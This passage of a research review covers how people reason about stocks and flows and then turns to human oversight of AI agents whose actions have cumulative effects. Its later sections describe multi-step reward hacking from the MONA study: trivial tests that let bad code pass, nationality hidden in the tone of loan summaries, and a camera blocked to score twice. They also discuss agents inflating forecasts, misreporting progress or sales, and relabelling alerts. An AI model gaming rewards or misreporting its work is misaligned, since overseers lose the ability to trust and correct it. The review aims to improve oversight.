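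*Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) describes a much larger test. Among 260 students at the University of Texas at Dallas, the median variance was 14% lower with the chart (p = .22). Among 224 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, it was 36% lower (p = .048). Katok and Hyndman call this a partial replication. The two results combined are stronger evidence than either alone, with a p-value of about .025, though this again treats teammates as independent.

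At both universities, a few players' orders were so erratic that they dominated the averages. In Madison, the average variance was four times as high with the chart as without it, even though the median was lower. The chart probably helps typical players somewhat, but there is no sign that it prevents the worst failures.

In *Response to Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”* (2022), Croson and Donohue suggest the chart may have helped less in Dallas because some students played from home and were less sure what their teammates knew or were paying attention to. They also wonder whether today's students know more about supply chains. If so, they still played less steadily without the chart than participants in the original experiment, with a higher median variance at both universities.

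### Diagrams of what feeds what

The chart shows how large each stock is but not what causes it to change. Causal diagrams show those causes but not the stock's size, and they could help people who keep draining a stock without reducing its inflow.

*Treating symptoms or root causes* (Müller, 2026) tested this with 47 people who knew nothing about trimming horses' hooves. If part of a hoof grows too long, it can pull neighbouring parts open, and the cracks become infected. Disinfecting a crack removes the infection, but it comes back within days unless someone corrects the shape of the hoof.

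Each participant rated six treatments for each of five hoof problems and chose the best one. One treatment addressed only the symptom, two corrected a cause near the problem, and one corrected an earlier cause elsewhere on the hoof. The other two were useless or harmful. The amount of causal information varied by problem. The table shows which treatments people chose.

| Information about each treatment | Symptom | Nearby cause | Distant cause | Useless or harmful |
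|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 53% | 32% | 4% | 11% |
| Whether it helps or harms | 38% | 60% | 2% | 0% |
| Main mechanism added | 47% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| Every step of the mechanism | 47% | 34% | 19% | 0% |
| Every step, plus other influences | 47% | 30% | 23% | 0% |

Even the simplest diagram stopped people from choosing useless or harmful treatments. More detail made them much more willing to treat a distant cause, but they did so instead of treating nearby causes. With the simplest diagram, 62% chose to treat a cause of any kind, compared with 53% for each of the more detailed ones, so there is no sign that explaining the mechanism made quick fixes less appealing.

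Some participants said they preferred the one-step treatment because it was most directly connected to the problem. A longer chain can make an action look less certain, even if it is meant to explain why the action works. Müller also points out that disinfecting the crack may be necessary, so some people may have chosen it as a first measure rather than a complete solution. Experienced hoof trimmers would probably choose differently.

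The diagrams also didn't show how the infection would develop over the following weeks, which would have shown most clearly what was wrong with the quick fix. A forecast for each treatment would show one line dropping and soon rising again, and another staying down. Müller didn't test such forecasts, but that would be a natural next experiment.

The earlier research that Müller reviews gives little reason to expect diagrams alone to help much. Diagrams helped people control simulated systems in some experiments but not in others, and adding even one or two unnecessary boxes to a diagram could make people's choices worse.

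Words may help people interpret a diagram. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people causal diagrams with either a direct explanation or a story containing the same facts. In the main analysis, the odds of a correct answer were 1.55 times as high with the story as with the explanation, but the 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 7.10, which is too wide to tell which text is better. Everyone saw the diagrams, so the experiment didn't test whether the diagrams helped. In a separate study, 24 people could freely use the diagram, the explanation and the story. They started with the diagram and turned to the text when they were unsure which way an effect ran or how it worked.

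### How a tool can mislead

A forecast is only as good as the flows it includes. Suppose the repair department's forecast leaves out one job a week that comes back because the repair failed. If S(H) is the true backlog after H weeks, the forecast is:

F(H) = S(H) − H

The forecast is 1 job too low after one week and 30 too low after 30 weeks. With overtime, it would show 40 jobs waiting in week 30 when there were 70. A mistake in the starting number is less serious, because an extra 5 jobs at the start would make the forecast wrong by only 5 throughout.

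The error stops growing if the stock affects its own flows. In Sterman's factory example, engineers remove defects faster when there are more of them. A forecast that left out one new defect per million each year would be wrong by at most 0.75 defects per million.

Whether the missing flow changes the decision depends on which options it affects. If one failed repair a week comes back under both plans, both forecasts are wrong by the same amount, and training still breaks even in week 20. But if repairs fail only when tired staff work overtime, the overtime backlog falls by one job a week instead of two. Training then breaks even in week 14, so a manager who used the forecast to plan for week 16 would choose overtime even though training would be ahead by then.

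A forecast can also mislead even when every number in it is correct. Overtime looks better by 20 jobs if the forecast stops at week 10, but training looks better by 20 if it continues to week 30. Whoever sets the horizon can decide the ranking, perhaps without meaning to. Showing the break-even time next to the forecast would warn the user that the ranking is about to change.

People can catch a missing flow by counting the stock from time to time. If the department counts its waiting jobs every ten weeks and restarts the forecast from the true number, the error never exceeds ten jobs. A growing gap between forecast and count also shows that a flow is missing, but only to someone who knows the two should agree. So even people with good tools benefit from knowing the accumulation rule.

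### Language models

A language model could turn a description of a problem into a running total, a forecast or a diagram, which would help people who have the facts but no suitable tool. There is little research on how well this works for stocks and flows.

Most of the tests measure related skills. *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams* tested three widely used models on real questions from a graduate course, and reports that earlier evidence on their ability to solve core problems in the field was very limited. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) tested whether models can extract causal diagrams from text and discuss how a system behaves. *Simulation and ChatGPT* compared an older ChatGPT's forecasts with those of a simulation and found that it understood the structure of a model but missed subtler behaviour. Current models are much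 more capable and can write and run a simulation instead of guessing its result.

Language models still make errors with accumulated quantities. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible* (2026) tested models on company accounts. It lists trouble converting cumulative totals into amounts for each period among the typical failures of large models. For example, if a company has taken in 30 million by the end of June and 50 million by the end of September, it took in 20 million in the third quarter. A model that answers 50 million has mistaken the running total for the flow.

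No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people make better decisions about a stock when they have a language model's answer. Such an experiment should include some wrong answers, because a user who can't work out the stock may accept a wrong answer as readily as a correct one. It could also test whether people catch more mistakes when the model lists the inflow, outflow and stock for each period, since they could then check any line with one addition and one subtraction.

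## Judging AI agents' actions whose effects add up

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing code, answering messages or changing settings, and a human overseer approves, rejects or scores those actions. Some actions change a flow, so their effects keep building up after the overseer's review. An overseer who makes the common mistakes in reasoning about stocks and flows may approve an action that helps at first but does harm within weeks.

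No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested overseers on judging agents' actions whose effects add up. There are separate studies of people checking agents' work and of students solving stock-and-flow problems. Together, their results suggest that the best aid would be a forecast of the stock that doesn't come from the agent, shown next to the flows it is based on.

### Training an agent on approval

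Overseers' mistakes can do lasting damage when developers use their judgements to train the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise its total reward for a whole task. If the reward is flawed, the agent may find a plan that earns a high score over several steps in a way nobody wanted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking and propose to prevent it by training the agent on each step separately:

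reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be later. Because later rewards don't count, the agent has no reason to set up a trick that would earn reward only later. It can still learn long plans if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer. The method's full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, because the agent's training is short-sighted while the overseer looks ahead.

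Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them. In the second, a model summarised loan applications before deciding on them. With ordinary training, it learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. In the third, an agent on a grid learned with ordinary training to block a camera with a box so that it could score twice. The agents trained with MONA learned none of these tricks.

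No human overseers took part. In the coding task, a language model scored the tests for correctness. In the loan task, another language model penalised any mention of nationality. In the grid task, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that behaved as they wanted, then added random errors to the approval. The agent behaved well more consistently when the approval was more accurate. With large errors, it could still behave well, but only if it was trained to look several steps ahead instead of one.

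Overseers who expect a stock to stay level because its flows are level will tend to err in the same direction, and training will reinforce the actions they wrongly favour. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a growing problem would eventually lower the agent's rewards and count against the action that caused it. MONA deliberately removes this correction, so the agent's training depends on the overseer's foresight to account for all of an action's later effects.

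Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the agents of early 2025, whose failures people could usually detect and fix. But wrong judgements can distort other kinds of training too. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a study of AI judges, points out that rejecting successful runs removes useful examples from the training data, while accepting failed runs adds bad ones.

### A backlog of alerts

Suppose an agent works for a security team with a backlog of 100 alerts. Every day 20 new alerts arrive and the team clears 20. Action A clears 30 extra alerts now but adds 2 arrivals a day from then on, perhaps because it closes alerts without fixing their causes. Action B clears no extra alerts but removes 1 arrival a day, perhaps by repairing a faulty sensor. After t days, the backlog is:

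With A: 100 − 30 + 2t

With B: 100 − t

| Backlog after | 1 day | 5 days | 10 days | 15 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither action | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Action A | 72 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 130 |
| Action B | 99 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 70 |

B overtakes A after day 10, and A becomes worse than doing nothing after day 15.

An overseer who scores only today's change in the backlog gives A 28 points and B 1 point, so training makes the agent more likely to choose A. A correct score would also count the next 29 days, when the backlog grows by 58 with A and falls by 29 with B. The total scores would be −30 for A and 30 for B.

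Overseers can also go wrong while trying to look ahead. An overseer who treated the stock as constant, as many students did in Cronin and colleagues' warm-up problem, would expect the backlog to stay at 72 with A and 99 with B. They would approve A, believing they had considered the future.

A rough estimate is enough for the overseer to choose correctly. Someone who counted only half of the build-up would predict 100 alerts with A and 85 with B on day 30, and would still correctly choose B. They would choose A only if they counted less than a third of the build-up. An aid that gets people to estimate the build-up even roughly could therefore prevent the worst mistakes.

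Splitting the work into small steps makes the build-up harder to notice, though Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. Suppose the agent takes a tenth of action A every day. Each time, it clears 3 extra alerts but permanently adds 0.2 arrivals a day. The backlog falls to 79 by day 15, returns to 100 by day 29 and reaches 286 by day 60. Each approval seems harmless because it adds only one alert every five days, but the arrival rate is now a stock too, and every approval raises it.

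### What happens when people check agents' work

Overseers often won't be able to examine each step an agent takes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, notes that an agent can't run unattended if someone has to review every action in advance. In several recent experiments, people have therefore judged finished work.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company had about five minutes per case to decide whether an agent had answered a question correctly. They were right 73% of the time with the usual record of the agent's steps and 77% with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. If each judgement is independent, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −13 to 21 percentage points, so it is unclear whether the display helped.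 The display made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the process and 65% when shown a list of requirements, though the tasks differed. An overseer could make the same mistake with action A, because closing alerts is a reasonable action for a security agent.

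In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced defects its automatic checks didn't catch. They fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they failed.

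One task resembled a stock-and-flow problem. The agent had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed this defect 75% of the time, more often than any other. They could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. An overseer considering action A has no such quick test, because the harm would come later.

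People can also protect themselves by stopping an agent when it does something unexpected. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), this was largely why participants who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative interfaces in 14 of 16 tasks. But switching between the agent's plan and the live screen divided some participants' attention, and they missed actions. People who watch for unexpected behavior probably wouldn't stop action A, because its first visible effect is a shorter backlog.

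### Which aids could an overseer use?

An overseer may have only minutes for each case, and the next case may involve an unfamiliar stock, so what overseers learn from lessons and practice has to last and carry over to unfamiliar stocks. All the evidence on how these aids affect stock-and-flow reasoning comes from students and other volunteers who weren't overseeing AI.

Redrawing the flows as bars or pictures is of little use to an overseer, because software with the data to do this can usually draw the stock too.

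Analogies are poorly suited to judging AI agents' actions whose effects add up. Someone would have to find a suitable analogy for every new case, and there is only weak evidence that people carry over what they learn from one. An analogy could even make their judgments worse if they respond to how good an action sounds, since "clearing the backlog" sounds better than "repairing a sensor".

Prompts take only seconds, but they would help only overseers who already know the accumulation rule, and there is no evidence that the effect lasts. Results from Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that alertness may fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. This evidence is weak because the second group had only six people.

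Teaching has the best evidence of transfer, and repeated practice in a simulator has some. It isn't clear how long either benefit lasts, or whether it would improve decisions about an agent. A few hours of training could still be worthwhile for someone who will judge thousands of actions.

The most direct evidence of better decisions comes from tools, though the gains were modest. Unlike a lesson, a tool can also handle a stock the overseer has never seen.

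### Forecasts, written estimates and training

For the alerts, a forecast of the stock would show 130 for A and 70 for B on day 30. It should also show that the lines cross on day 10. The overseer could read it in seconds and would not have to do the step that people most often get wrong.

The main objection is that somebody has to know how each action changes the flows. Adding up the effects won't reveal A's harm if nobody realises that A adds arrivals, and leaving out a flow can make the forecast more wrong every day. But the estimates can be rough, because B is better on day 30 as long as A's extra arrivals and B's prevented arrivals total more than 1 a day. The estimated total is 3, so B would still be better even if both figures were twice their true values.

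People may also trust the forecast too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this when people checked facts in AI-written answers. In cases where the AI was unsure, showing people its search results and selected quotes raised their accuracy from 69% to 73%. When people also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they were not significantly more accurate than when working unaided, because they did worse when the AI was wrong.

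It is unclear whether overseers would treat "130 alerts" as evidence or as a final judgment. Showing the starting backlog and the daily change next to the number would at least let them check it. For action A, they would only need to calculate 70 + 30 × 2.

Requiring a written estimate would make the overseer commit to a number before seeing the forecast. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide before seeing AI advice reduced their over-reliance on it. If an overseer writes 72 and the forecast then shows 130, they have a reason to find out why. The team can also compare the estimates with later counts to see which overseers need help, although under MONA those counts shouldn't change the reward for the action.

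An estimate alone would probably help much less, since about half of the students in the warm-up problem got theirs wrong. Writing down a wrong number might make some overseers more attached to it. Estimates also take time, so it would make sense to require them only when an action might change a flow.

AI monitors could help find those actions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on identifying consequential decisions in software work and locating the evidence for them. Grouping related evidence before giving it to the models improved their performance in most settings. The experiments did not test whether people made better decisions using the models' findings.

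Prior training would help overseers notice what a forecast leaves out, such as whether closed alerts come back. Familiarity with agents may not be enough. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, experienced programmers fixed more hidden defects than beginners (57% compared with 17%), but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The most successful training courses took weeks or months, though, and still left many mistakes. Training may also change which tools are useful. With practice, the unassisted accuracy of Jain and colleagues' raters rose from 75% to 83%. The search results and quotes then no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate. If the same happens with forecasts, a tool that helps new overseers could hinder experienced ones, so developers should test it on both.

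For most overseers, the forecast is the best starting point because it takes the least time and knowledge for each case. A short lesson on missing flows would make it safer, and a written estimate seems worth the time for actions with large or irreversible effects. These are inferences from studies of students and of people doing other kinds of checking.

### Who supplies the forecast?

The forecast shouldn't come only from the agent, even though the agent may know the most about what its action will do. Farquhar and colleagues show that an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well. For example, an agent that left out A's extra arrivals could forecast a backlog of 70 on day 30 for A, the same as for B.

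Agents also make honest mistakes. In Kaddour, Patel and colleagues' *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), AI models estimated the chance that agents built on the same model had fixed a software problem. One model's estimates averaged 77%, but the true success rate was 22%. Telling the models to look for bugs before estimating reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. The estimates came from separate copies of the models, so asking a second copy isn't enough to get an independent opinion.

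More recent models have similar problems. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on simulated household tasks. The models often reported progress when nothing had changed, and failed to detect when earlier progress had been undone. A forecast based on such reports would start from a wrong estimate of the stock. In *KiranaBench* (2026), where language models run a simulated shop for a month, one model reported wrong sales figures on 27% of days and another on 6%. Agents may also fail to detect the consequences later, since the agents in *RetailBench* (2026) often failed to follow up on delayed effects of their own actions.

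Overseers can't fix this by making every forecast more pessimistic, because agents can apparently overestimate both their chance of success and the time they need. In *AgentTime* (2026), agents predicted how long they would need for a task, and 63% to 83% of each model's forecasts were too high.

Simulating the consequences separately could remove the agent's influence, but researchers disagree about how safe this is. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from a simulated customer. The customer rated one chatbot straight after each conversation, and the other after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. In a test with 200 people, the regret rate was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation should be independent of what the chatbot said, so that the chatbot gains nothing by raising false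 hopes.

Farquhar and colleagues object that simulated outcomes can bring back multi-step reward hacking. In their loan task, they tried basing the approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent again learned to convey the applicant's nationality through its tone, because the copy then made decisions that scored better.

A forecast that only adds up flows should avoid most of this problem, because it doesn't simulate anyone's later decisions. The agent could state how much it expects each flow to change, and a calculator outside its control could work out the stock. The overseer could then compare the stated changes with what happened after similar past actions. This still wouldn't stop an agent from relabelling alerts so that they no longer count towards the backlog, because relabelling takes only one step and MONA prevents only tricks that need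 several.
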